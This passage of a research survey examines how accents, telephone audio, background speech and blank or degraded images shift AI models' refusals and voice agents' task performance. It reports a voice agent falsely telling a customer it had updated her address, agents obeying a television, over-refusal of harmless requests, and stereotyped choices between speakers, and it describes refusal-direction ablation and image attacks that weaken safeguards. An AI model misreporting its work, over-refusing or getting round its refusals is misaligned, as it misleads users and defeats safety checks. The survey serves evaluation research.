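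The results are evidence against a large general effect of accent on refusals of harmful requests, but they do not rule out a smaller effect or an effect of a particular accent. They also do not show whether accent affects over-refusal, because *RedVox* cannot detect it.

Accents can affect other decisions. The stronger models in *VoxSafeBench* distinguished native from non-native accents 80.5% to 90.0% of the time when asked. When a model had to choose between two speakers who said the same thing, it seldom stayed neutral. Gemini-3-Flash's choices leaned significantly towards the stereotype in all five comparisons, including one between majority and minority accents in questions about criminality. The wording of the task exaggerated the problem, since offering a neutral option raised the average share of fair answers from 2.8% to 14.3%. Even then, most answers favoured one speaker without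 a good reason.

### Polite but less helpful

A model can also answer everyone but give some people worse advice. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,880 answers from three open speech models. They wrote 40 everyday questions on subjects such as salaries, housing and workplace safety. Voice-cloning software read each question in six accents, with one male and one female voice per accent, both with and without hesitations.

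The answers were about equally polite across accents. When a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared pairs of answers to the same question, 88% of its comparisons for respectfulness were ties. Helpfulness varied more. Answers to the Eastern European voices won 142 helpfulness comparisons and lost 192 (p = 0.007). That p-value assumes the researchers had chosen the accent in advance, and adjusting for the fact that it was the worst of six raises it to about 0.04. When the judge instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the differences between accents were not statistically significant.

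Human raters noticed clearer differences. Eighteen people chose the most and least helpful of four answers without knowing which accent had prompted each one. Their 420 rankings imply that people would prefer the answer to an Eastern European voice over the answer to a mainstream US voice only about 36% of the time, and the answer to a Chinese-accented voice over the US one 38% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant. The judge model also placed the Eastern European voices at or near the bottom, but when it ranked answers in a similar way, the differences were not significant. An evaluator who relied only on a model judge could therefore miss a gap that users would notice.

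People would prefer answers to Indian voices over answers to US voices about 55% of the time, while Southern British voices did worse than US ones, so the difference was not simply between native speakers and everyone else. Quality also varied more between models than between accents. The judge rated 879 answers 1 or 2 for helpfulness, usually because the advice was vague and generic. Of these, 568 came from OmniVinci, 307 from LFM2-Audio and only four from Qwen3-Omni.

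Mishearing may explain part of the gap in LFM2-Audio. When asked to transcribe the questions, it got 57.4% of the words wrong for Eastern European voices and 15.1% for Southern British ones, although it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. Mishearing is a poor explanation for the gap in OmniVinci, which transcribed the Eastern European voices more accurately than any others.

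The individual voices may matter as much as the accents. The Eastern European woman's voice received the lowest average score for helpfulness, 3.15, and the Southern British woman's the highest, 3.62. The Eastern European man's voice scored about 3.5, so the gap between two speakers with the same accent was about 0.35, compared with 0.47 between the highest and lowest of all 12 voices. The study used only one man and one woman per accent, so it cannot separate the effect of an accent from that of the particular speaker or of flaws in the cloned voice. Separating them would require several speakers per accent, with recorded as well as cloned voices.

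A companion study, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), used the same questions and cloned voices but measured the answers without a judge. LFM2-Audio's answers to the Eastern European woman's voice were closer to the topic of the question than its answers to the man's, but 18 words shorter on average. Answer length may therefore explain some of the difference in helpfulness.

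People in the study also reacted to selected answers, either as observers or after speaking the questions themselves. Some thought the AI had been gentler with a feminine voice or had taken a man more seriously. But the researchers had assigned the answers to the voices at random, so these impressions are not evidence of how the models treat men and women. The blind rankings of the 2,880 answers are better evidence because the voice could not influence those raters.

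Several participants objected to an answer in which the AI asked the speaker to repeat the question in English, when the speaker had already used English. One called it "very rude" and suggested the AI should have said what it thought it heard and asked for clarification. That would also be safer, since a speaker can correct a mistaken guess before the AI acts on it.

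## What do telephone lines, noise and lost audio do?

A telephone line removes part of every caller's voice, and noise or gaps in the connection may remove more. Researchers have tested how well voice agents serve customers in these conditions, but they have done very little to test whether the agents still refuse harmful requests.

### What a telephone line removes

Ordinary telephone systems measure the sound wave 8,000 times a second, which captures only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, half the sampling rate. Higher frequencies would be recorded as false lower ones, so a filter removes them before the wave is measured. Traditional lines also cut very low frequencies, which leaves roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz.

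The system then stores each measurement in eight bits, which allows 256 values. Evenly spaced values would be too coarse for quiet sounds, so G.711, the long-established standard for telephone audio, spaces them unevenly. In its μ-law version, common in North America and Japan, a measurement x between −1 and 1 becomes approximately

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. F(0.01) is about 0.23, so the quietest 1% of the range gets about 23% of the values. The rounding leaves a faint hiss, which usually matters much less than the missing frequencies.

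Internet calls also divide the sound into packets, typically 20 milliseconds long. If a packet never arrives, the receiving software fills the gap with silence or an estimate of the missing sound. One missing packet can remove the short burst that begins a "t" or a "p", and several in a row can remove a syllable.

Vowels stay clear over the telephone because the frequencies that distinguish them are mostly below 3,000 Hz. But "s" has much of its energy above 4,000 Hz, and when the line removes those frequencies, "sailing" can sound like "failing". In a full sentence, the context usually shows which word the caller meant. Context doesn't help with the letters in a name or reference number, which is why people say "S for sugar".

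Tests of voice agents often use better audio than a telephone line carries. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a sampling rate of 16 kHz, which preserves frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) used 24 kHz. Converting a telephone call to 16 kHz before it reaches the agent does not restore the frequencies the telephone line filtered out.

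Software that cleans up a call can make the telephone's effect worse. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) built filters that keep the caller's voice and remove everyone else's. With one of these filters, a transcriber got 204 of the callers' words right across six noisy calls in wideband audio, but only 120 when the calls went over a simulated telephone line. Without the filter, it got 220 right on the telephone line. The faint noise that telephone equipment can add above the speech band was new to the filter, and removing that noise first raised the count from 120 to 170. Quiet telephone calls lost little. Six calls are too few for a precise estimate.

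### From one misheard word to a wrong decision

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caller who wants to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. Noise obscures the number, and the agent interprets it as "fifty". The telephone's frequency range alone does not necessarily cause this error, but the final "n" of "fifteen" is quiet, and a burst of noise or a short gap can hide it.

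The consequences depend on what the caller wanted. In the original example, the agent sends the package to the wrong house. If the caller's dog has eaten fifteen grams of dark chocolate, the agent hears "fifty" and gives advice for a much larger dose. The opposite mistake, hearing "fifteen" for "fifty", could delay a trip to the vet. If the caller gives her house number to prove who she is, the agent finds that it does not match her record and wrongly refuses to help.

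Asking a question such as "Was that one five or five zero?" before acting would prevent all three errors. Ivry and colleagues point out that an agent can also act too soon. If the caller says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and noise covers the start of the correction, the agent may place the order before she finishes.

An agent must also recognise that something is missing before it can ask about it. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) replaced recordings with silence and asked two open models to reason about them. Qwen2.5-Omni frequently reported that it could not hear anything, while Audio Flamingo 3 often produced reasoning about sounds that were not there.

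The same two models stayed accurate until added noise was as loud as the recording, or until about 60% of the recording was missing. But many of the questions asked, for example, which animal was making a sound or what emotion a speaker showed, which a model can often work out from any part of a recording. The models might do worse on details that are said only once, such as a caller's house number.

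### Customer service over a simulated telephone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors stop an agent from completing a task. Simulated callers brought 278 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, to voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A task counted as complete if the company's database ended up in the right state and the agent had given the caller the necessary information.

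In the March 2026 results, the agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks in clean conditions and 26% to 38% in realistic ones, with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

The researchers also added each difficulty separately to the 114 retail tasks.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise and lost audio | 40% | 67% | 46% |
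| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Turn-taking (interruptions, coughs, asides) | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All together | 30% | 45% | 39% |

On average, accents lowered completion by 10 percentage points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4, but the effects differed widely between agents. With accents, xAI's agent lost 38% of its clean performance and Google's lost only 2%. Turn-taking was the worst single difficulty for Google's agent but did not seem to harm xAI's.

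The effect of noise is too small to be sure of. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice, and OpenAI's agent averaged 67.5% with clean audio. If one run gave 71%, the other must have given about 64%, and that gap of about 7 points is larger than the effect of noise on any agent. The noise condition also combines street sounds, muffled speech and gaps of 150 milliseconds, so the results don't show what lost audio does by itself.

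The effect of accents on xAI's agent is much larger than the difference between runs, but accent may not be the only cause. The study used five synthetic accented voices for this condition. One was also instructed to sound far away, and two to sound hurried and annoyed.

*τ-Voice* also does not show how telephone audio affects the agents' performance. Calls in both the clean and realistic conditions went through G.711 at 8 kHz, so the codec cannot explain the difference between them. It may explain part of the gap between voice and text, but so may the choice of model, because GPT-5 is not one of the models behind the voice agents and GPT-4.1 completed only 54% of the tasks in text. Repeating the clean calls with the same agents and wideband audio would isolate the telephone's effect.

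Two people examined 91 failed calls and attributed 77 of the failures to the agent rather than to the simulated caller. The main obstacle was the identity check. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then could not open the account. Spelling is hard for any listener to follow over the telephone, because letters such as B, D, P and T differ only in a brief consonant.

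In one call, a customer named Mei Patel wanted to exchange a puzzle and correct her address. Google's agent tried to look her up with an email address it had invented, then found her by name and postcode. It made only one of the four changes she needed, but falsely told her that it had updated the address on an order. She could not see the database, so she would have hung up believing this.

### A television taken for the caller

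Background speech can do far more damage than other noise. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice agents in September 2026 on 100 calls to an electricity company's billing line. Every agent took each call three times, with different backgrounds. The researchers removed calls spoiled by faults in the test, leaving 3,798.

The agents completed 38.7% of calls with no background sound, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Nine of the 14 agents completed fewer than 5% of the television calls. In the call records, agents mistook the television for the caller, replied to it, or stopped mid-reply because of it.

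Meyer and colleagues set all the backgrounds to the same average level, only 0.3% of the energy of a reference speech signal. Street noise at that level made no clear difference, so the television was not drowning out the caller. Unlike the other backgrounds, it contained intelligible speech. *τ-Voice* also played television news in some of its noisy calls but does not report a separate result for them.

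Many voice agents detect speech without identifying who is speaking. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of conversations with voice agents, describes how these agents start a new turn whenever they identify a sound as speech. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) presents a program that tries to detect whether speech is meant for the device. Television dialogue that sounded like a question was the most common cause of its false alarms.

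A speech model could notice that the voice has changed but may still rely on the words. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, give the example of one person asking "Should we order the new pasta?" and another replying "No, let's just get the usual." As text, this could be one person changing their mind. They tested models on such exchanges and on versions in which a single voice spoke both parts, and found that existing models often treated two speakers as one.

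A second voice can also change what a model concludes about the rest of its input. When Mousavi and colleagues added a voice that repeated a wrong answer, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on questions about animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. The added voice was no louder than the original recording.

Better settings would probably help some of the agents in *VAmoS Part Deux*. The researchers ran one with its noise removal off and used two of OpenAI's models without noise reduction. Zolkepli's best filter reduced how often an agent mistakenly stopped speaking when another voice was on the line, from 9.35 to 0.85 times per minute of the agent's own speech. But the filter learns the caller's voice from the loudest three seconds of audio so far. If the television is the loudest sound before the caller speaks, the filter may keep the sound of the television instead of the caller's voice.

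### Why these are safety failures

A voice agent that mishears a customer's postcode during an identity check may wrongly turn her away. This over-refusal could stop her from freezing a stolen card. The agent could also let a stranger into her account, which would mean helping someone it should have refused.

Making the check more tolerant of mishearing means it rejects fewer genuine callers but may accept more strangers. The agents in *VAmoS Part Deux* verified callers with a tool that accepted names that sounded roughly like the name on record. About 29% of the successful calls (336) depended on this tolerance, and a stricter tool would have locked out many genuine callers after three failed attempts. The tolerance also makes it easier for a stranger to pass the check, although they would still need the account number and one other detail.

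The same conflict affects what an agent says after a failed check. In *VAmoS Bench*, which concerns credit cards, Meyer and colleagues found that agents were good at refusing to act for unverified callers but would still tell them which detail was wrong. That information could help an honest caller on a bad line correct a misheard postcode, but it could also help an impostor guess again.

Obeying a bystander is a safety failure because permission depends on who is speaking. If an agent hears "Yes, cancel it" from a television or someone else in the room and obeys, it has acted without the account holder's consent. A test that uses only typed requests cannot find this failure, because the sentence is harmless in itself and reads the same whoever says it. *DuplexAct* comes closer to testing for it by requiring a model to stay silent during irrelevant speech and to leave the content of that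 speech out of later answers.

Someone in the background may also overhear private information. In *VoxSafeBench*'s privacy tests, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro took background speech into account in 94.3% of cases, while GPT-4o-Audio did so in only 8.3%.

*VAmoS Part Deux* does not show how often a television caused an unauthorised change rather than a call that achieved nothing. Agents followed the rule against using or revealing account data before verification in 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict. But an agent that failed to verify the caller could also pass this check, so the figure is a poor measure of whether genuine customers got through.

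### Refusals over the telephone

No published study appears to have compared how often models refuse harmful requests in narrowband (telephone-grade) and wideband copies of the same recordings. *RedVox* attached silence and noise to typed requests, which doesn't test how models respond when the spoken request itself is degraded.

The nearest evidence is from 2024, when OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* mentioned "anecdotal evidence" that low-quality audio, background noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less robust, but gave no figures. OpenAI's main comparison of text and speech used synthetic voices and found little difference, with 95% of answers not unsafe in text and 93% in audio.

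OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes much more extensive voice testing, including recordings from real users and attempts by testers to break the model's safeguards with altered audio. It reports safety by type of harm, without separate results for poor audio or telephone calls. Two months later, OpenAI offered the model to developers for telephone calls and said that it handled background noise better (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The public evidence therefore does not show how safely the model behaves on telephone calls.

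Task-completion results cannot fill this gap. They show that agents often misunderstand callers or follow the wrong voice, but not how this affects safety. An agent that misunderstands a caller can comply with a harmful request, refuse a harmless one or give a safe answer by accident.

The size of the effect on task completion does not carry over to refusals either. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of mishearing any given letter or word. A twelve-letter email address has a 54% chance of coming through intact, and a single wrong letter is enough to fail the identity check. A request for how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught contains several clues to its purpose. If any one of three clues would be enough for a refusal, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 8,000. Errors on a real line tend to come in bursts, so the true chance would be higher, but still far lower than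 the chance of getting the address wrong.

A bad line is therefore likely to disrupt openly harmful requests less than customer-service tasks. The risk is greater when a request's harmfulness depends on one word or number, such as the dose of a medicine.

Researchers prepared 588 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests for *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), which would supply much of the material for a direct test. Giving a model each recording both unaltered and through a telephone codec would show whether the line changes its refusals of harmful or harmless requests. All the recordings use the same synthetic voice, though, so the result might not hold for real callers, especially those whose speech voice agents already recognise poorly.

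## What do blurred, compressed or empty images do to refusals?

An image can lose detail before it reaches a model because the camera shook, the room was dark, or a messaging app compressed the file. How the loss should affect refusals depends on what the image contributes to the request.

Suppose someone photographs a handwritten note asking how to poison a neighbour's dog. The harmful request is in the picture, so if the note is too blurred to read, the model has nothing to refuse. Someone else might photograph a packet next to a dog's bowl and ask "How much of this should I add?" The words are harmless, and the model needs the picture to tell whether the packet contains dog food or rat poison. If someone types the whole question about poisoning and attaches a photograph of a sofa, the picture is irrelevant, and the model should refuse even if the picture is blank.

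Irrelevant pictures have received the most thorough test, and they can change refusals a great deal.

### A blank image

Zhang and colleagues (not the team that compared Grok across languages) sent typed requests to 17 open models, with and without a plain white image attached. None of the requests mentioned an image. Five of the models can answer with or without reasoning first, and the team tested both modes, for a total of 22 settings. In each setting, the team sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank.

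The blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold (c) in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Model | Harmless refused: text only | Harmless refused: blank image | Harmful refused: text only | Harmful refused: blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
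| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% |

Qwen3-VL-2B had the largest rise in refusals of harmless requests, from 40.0% to 74.1%. The "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5, one of two from a project on safety training, had the largest fall in refusals of harmful requests, from 61.8% to 29.3%. The other version, "Mixed", became stricter.

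A developer who tested only with text would see almost no difference between the two 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. With a blank image attached, however, one refused 77.6% of the harmless requests and the other 27.8%. Zhang's team does not explain why some models become stricter and others looser.

In each of the 14 settings where refusals changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, both changed in the same direction. This is good evidence that the threshold moved, whatever the exact shape of the distributions. With the blank image, however, Pixtral-12B refused half as many harmful requests but about the same number of harmless ones, and its separation (d′) fell by 0.75. The study counts this as one of the looser settings, but Pixtral mainly became worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

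A stricter threshold can be an improvement. Gemma-3-12B refused 16 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but also 11 points more of the harmless ones. These harmless requests were ones that models tend to refuse, so an ordinary question about cooking would probably be affected much less.

The judge, another open model, labelled only whether each answer was a refusal. Some of the harmful requests that LLaVA no longer refused may have received useless answers, so the fall in refusals is an upper limit on the increase in harmful help. The labels seem reliable, since a second judge agreed with 95.3% of them and found a clear shift in 18 settings. But the results cover only open models, without the filters a company might add to a commercial service.

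### Photographs and filler text

When Zhang and colleagues attached an everyday photograph instead of the blank white image, the shifts were about as large on average and had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the blank image, so the effect did not depend on the image being white. Using a smaller image, a larger one or a group of four small ones never reversed a clear shift. In most of the settings where the researchers could shrink the image, the smallest version had at least 77% of the effect of the standard one.

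These results suggest that a blurred photograph of a sofa would usually have about the same effect as a sharp one, although the study did not test blurred photographs. Two exceptions to the general pattern were GLM-4.6V-Flash and MiMo-VL-7B, both without reasoning. GLM-4.6V-Flash refused 79.8% of harmful requests in text and 77.1% with a blank image, but only 61.5% with a set of 20 photographs. The blank image had the larger effect on MiMo-VL-7B, whose refusals of harmful requests fell from 93.9% to 69.6% with the blank image and to 87.5% with a photograph.

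An image also makes the input longer, because the model converts it into hundreds or thousands of tokens, the units in which it processes text. To test whether length alone caused the shift in the threshold, the researchers replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same length. Of the settings they tested this way, 15 had a clear shift. In 11 of those, the filler had much less effect than the image, or the opposite effect. In the other four, including Gemma-3-12B, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or farther, so length could explain the shift.

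### How the image reaches the decision

The models process their input from left to right, so what they compute at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the request, so it could not have changed how the model processed the request itself. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of those 19, so the image must have had its effect later, between the end of the request and the end of the answer.

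Zhang and colleagues tested this by preventing every position after the image from drawing on the image's tokens, while leaving the tokens in place to keep the input the same length. In MiMo-VL-7B, refusals of harmful requests had fallen from 93.9% to 67.9% in this run, and the block raised them to 96.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, the image had raised refusals from 46 to 82 of 100 harmless requests, and the block reduced them to 55. The block also undid part of the shift in both versions of LLaVA, but in those models the image comes before the request and may have changed how they processed the request. In a fifth model, Kimi-VL, the result was not statistically clear.

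With the image blocked, MiMo-VL-7B refused more often than it had with text alone, especially when requests were harmless (52.7%, against 42.6%). The image's content cannot explain the increase. The block itself may have had an effect, or the remaining tokens may have behaved differently because the image had moved them to later positions in the input.

Another experiment directly altered the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct. The researchers calculated the average change that the blank image made at the last position before the answer, then added that change to requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting the same change from requests with an image reduced refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Altering this single position therefore reproduced about half of the image's effect in this model.

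In three of the five models examined, an internal signal associated with refusal had already shifted before the answer began. In the other two, Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the signal had not shifted, although their refusals also changed, so the models may not all work the same way.

### Does the text decide?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They tested ten open models with text alone and with seven kinds of image, including a blank one. Zhang's team calls this conclusion incorrect.

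Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text. Most of the models therefore started with refusal rates above 90% and had little room to become stricter. The requests were also probably too obviously harmful for a small change in the threshold for refusing to matter. Their harmless requests were ordinary instructions that models almost always follow. Zhang's team used more borderline requests, where a small change in that threshold can easily change the decision.

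Li's own figures also show that the blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6% on harmful requests and from 6.1% to 15.3% on harmless ones. These rates imply that c fell by about 0.58, not far from the 0.73 that Zhang's team measured for the same model on different requests. With an ordinary photograph, the model refused 37.1% of the harmless requests.

Li and colleagues are right that the text matters most when a request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Five of their ten models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests with every kind of image. But when a request is less clear-cut, the image can determine the outcome, so testing a model's safety with text alone is not enough.

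### Requests written inside pictures

When a harmful request is in an image, the model has to read it first. Li's team also paired images with a neutral typed instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. The models refused 61.7% to 100% of the time when the image contained a harmful request in writing, and 10.4% to 93.4% of the time when it showed a harmful scene instead. Some of this difference is reasonable because a scene's purpose can be unclear, but the difference suggests that refusals depend heavily on legible words.

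*Hawkeye* (2026) found that most of the commercial models it tested could read clean digital text down to a height of about 5 pixels, while accuracy on text in real scenes began to fall at about 20 pixels. GPT-4o, an older model, needed 7.2 pixels for clean text.

This may explain a result in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), a study of attacks. GPT-4o gave no harmful help with 50 requests written in letters 6 pixels high, but it refused only 10 of them and reported that it could not read the text in 35. A test that counted only harmful answers would have given it a perfect score, even though most of its answers were safe only because it could not read the request.

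The same study altered the pictures so that models could read more of them. This made GPT-4o refuse more often; it refused 28 of the requests and gave harmful help with one. When the text was heavily blurred, however, the alterations raised the rate of harmful help by 20 percentage points for a Mistral model and by 28 for Claude. The alterations were designed as an attack, so they may also have weakened refusals in some way other than making the pictures easier to read.

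Poor image quality can also increase refusals when text in the image remains legible. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images containing harmful written instructions. The study counts a flat refusal as over-refusal, because a good answer would describe the image and warn about the content without repeating dangerous details. Placing the text on a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusals from 70% to 82%. The GPT-5 and Gemini models changed by less than five points on average across all the alterations, which also included smaller text and rotation.

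Ren and colleagues suggest that safety training made GPT-4.1 oversensitive to noise. If so, noise should also make it refuse more of the test's harmless instructions, almost none of which it refused on a plain background. If only refusals of harmful text rose, the noise might instead have made the model focus more on the words.

Lowering an image's resolution can change which message a model reads, by hiding one text and revealing another. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on images with two overlaid texts, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, most of the models read the outlined text and missed the shaded one. At 64 by 64 pixels, the outlined text became illegible and they could read the shaded one. The study did not measure refusals.

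A model may also recognise text without using it. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), the gap between recognising written evidence in a document and using it to answer a question grew as resolution fell. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was zero at 144 dots per inch and 25.8 percentage points at 48. If the same happens with safety, a model might be able to transcribe the word "poison" from a poor scan but still fail to use it when deciding how to answer.

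### When the model needs the picture

A model that cannot read the packet by the dog's bowl should say so and ask what is in it. This response is neither a safety refusal nor unsafe compliance, but in practice it is easy to confuse with a safety refusal because both can amount to "I can't answer".

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied abstaining for lack of evidence, although they often called it refusal. They asked three open models harmless questions about clear photographs, with either an ordinary instruction or one to be cautious and answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. On one set of everyday questions, Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained with the ordinary instruction but abstained 32% of the time with the cautious one.

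Gupta and Chakraborty used blur to check whether a model that abstained was still using the picture. They blurred each photograph heavily and measured how much this changed the score the model assigned to the first word of its original answer. If the model had stopped using the picture, blurring should have had little effect on the score. The score changed even when the model had abstained, so they conclude that the models could still extract the answer from the picture but suppressed it.

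The blur test alone does not establish this, because a model that replies "Not visible" after failing to find a bus in a photograph is also using the picture. A further experiment, which suppressed the internal pattern associated with abstaining, gives better evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions on the everyday questions fell from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%. The model had therefore been abstaining on many questions it could answer correctly.

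On another test, which asks whether an object is in the picture, the same change raised correct answers by 27 percentage points and wrong answers by 30, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The original count of abstentions on this test is also doubtful, because it included the reply "Not visible" to "Is there a car in the image?", which is a valid way of saying no.

These experiments show that a cautious instruction can make a model abstain from questions it could answer. They do not show whether blur makes models abstain more often. Every question was harmless, so they also do not show how blur affects refusals of harmful requests.

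Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, measured how often models abstained when asked to classify increasingly noisy photographs. Some of the models guessed when they had no other option. When "unknown" was allowed as an answer, models used it more as the noise increased and were more accurate on the photographs they did classify. This is close to the right behaviour for the blurred packet, though a wrong category is a much less serious mistake than wrong advice about poison.

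Some older evidence shows distorted pictures triggering refusals on safety grounds. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on harmless photographs with added noise, blur or JPEG compression. Google's Gemini Pro Vision refused eight of roughly 1,000 questions because the picture supposedly conflicted with its safety settings. The researchers think it mistook heavy distortion for explicit content. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus never made this mistake.

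All three models also declined to answer some questions only because the picture was too distorted, which the researchers consider good behaviour. More often, the models were too confident. For example, GPT-4V noticed a tag on a sheep's ear in the original image but reported nothing unusual after some noise was added, and it gave its confidence as 95% both times. *MMDT* (2025) found that GPT-4V rejected so many counting questions under severe blur that its accuracy fell to zero.

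### Compression, resolution and lighting

No published study appears to have sent models clear and degraded copies of the same harmful photographs, along with similar harmless ones, and compared the refusals. The effects of JPEG compression, low resolution and poor lighting are therefore largely unknown for the kinds of pictures people normally send.

Compression can change refusals when someone has deliberately altered an image to influence them. *PrivMark* (2026) adds a faint pattern to photographs to discourage models from revealing private information. The pattern raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 2.8% to 72.7%. Mild JPEG compression reduced the rate to 44.8% and strong compression to 23.7%, while shrinking the image by a tenth made almost no difference. Compression can also have the opposite effect. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) found that it made images designed to get past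 safeguards less effective. In both cases, compression damaged a delicate pattern that ordinary photographs do not contain, so neither result shows how it would affect refusals for ordinary photographs.

The closest research on ordinary photographs tests how well models judge whether a picture is private. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) found that LLaVA and Phi-3-V were both fairly robust to JPEG compression and changes in lighting, but Phi-3-V was more sensitive to noise. A model that mistakes a private picture for a public one could expose someone, while the opposite mistake could lead it to refuse harmless requests. But the models in this study only labelled pictures and did not have to decide whether to help with a request.

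Most other tests of poor images measure only accuracy, and the losses are often small. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a model answered 59.3% of questions correctly with the mildest blur and 55.3% with the strongest, while stronger JPEG compression and darker images made little difference. In *RobustMAD* (2026), small models that inspect products for defects lost 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points on blurred or poorly lit images. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) slightly blurred 100 pictures that two compact models had interpreted correctly, and each model then got three wrong. In *CLEAR* (2026), one model scored 56.4% with motion blur, 57.6% in dark images and 61.2% with JPEG compression when the degradation was severe.

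Refusals may change a lot even when accuracy falls only slightly. Attaching a blank image, which contains nothing to misread, raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points. Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a crucial detail. A model might correctly identify the kitchen, the bowl and the dog in a blurred photograph but be unable to read the one word on the packet that shows it is poison.

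## Why does refusal move when the request stays the same?

Attaching a silent recording or a blank picture to a typed request can change whether a model refuses, even though neither adds anything to the request. Changes like these have five plausible causes, and each leads to a prediction that evaluators can check.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training examples are mostly in standard English | Refusals get worse in other languages and dialects, even ones the model understands well | Compare refusals in varieties that the model handles equally well on ordinary tasks |
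| A variety is scarce in the training data, and the models that score answers disfavour it | Answers of every kind get worse, not just refusals | Send ordinary tasks along with the harmful requests |
| The model responds to particular words more than to meaning | Refusals follow alarming words in any dialect | Reword a harmless request in the same dialect |
| Sound or images shift the model's internal state | Refusals change even when the typed words don't | Attach a silent recording or a blank image |
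| The model misrecognises the input | The gap closes when the model gets the right words | Give the model a transcript as text |

### Safety training mostly in English

A model that learns to refuse almost entirely from English examples may not learn to refuse in Korean, even if it was trained on plenty of Korean text. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 572 harmful requests to three small open models in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 1.9% of the requests in English, 10.0% in Thai, 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Thai has less text available for training than Japanese or Korean, so a shortage of text cannot explain this order. A shortage of safety examples in Japanese and Korean could explain it, though the rates alone don't confirm this.

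To find out whether models learn refusal separately in each language, researchers have examined their activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a request. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in this space largely controls refusal in English. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, it starts by averaging the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and the same position in the text. The candidate direction is the difference:

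r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Researchers calculate r at many layers and positions and keep the version that affects refusals most. If they remove the activations' component along r at every layer, the model answers harmful requests it would normally refuse. If they add r at a single layer, the model refuses more.

Wang's team found that the direction calculated from English requests also controlled refusals in other languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked almost as well. Removing any of these directions made the models comply with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in every language where they had previously refused reliably. The models had therefore learned one refusal mechanism that works across languages, so Llama's problem in Korean is not the lack of a way to refuse.

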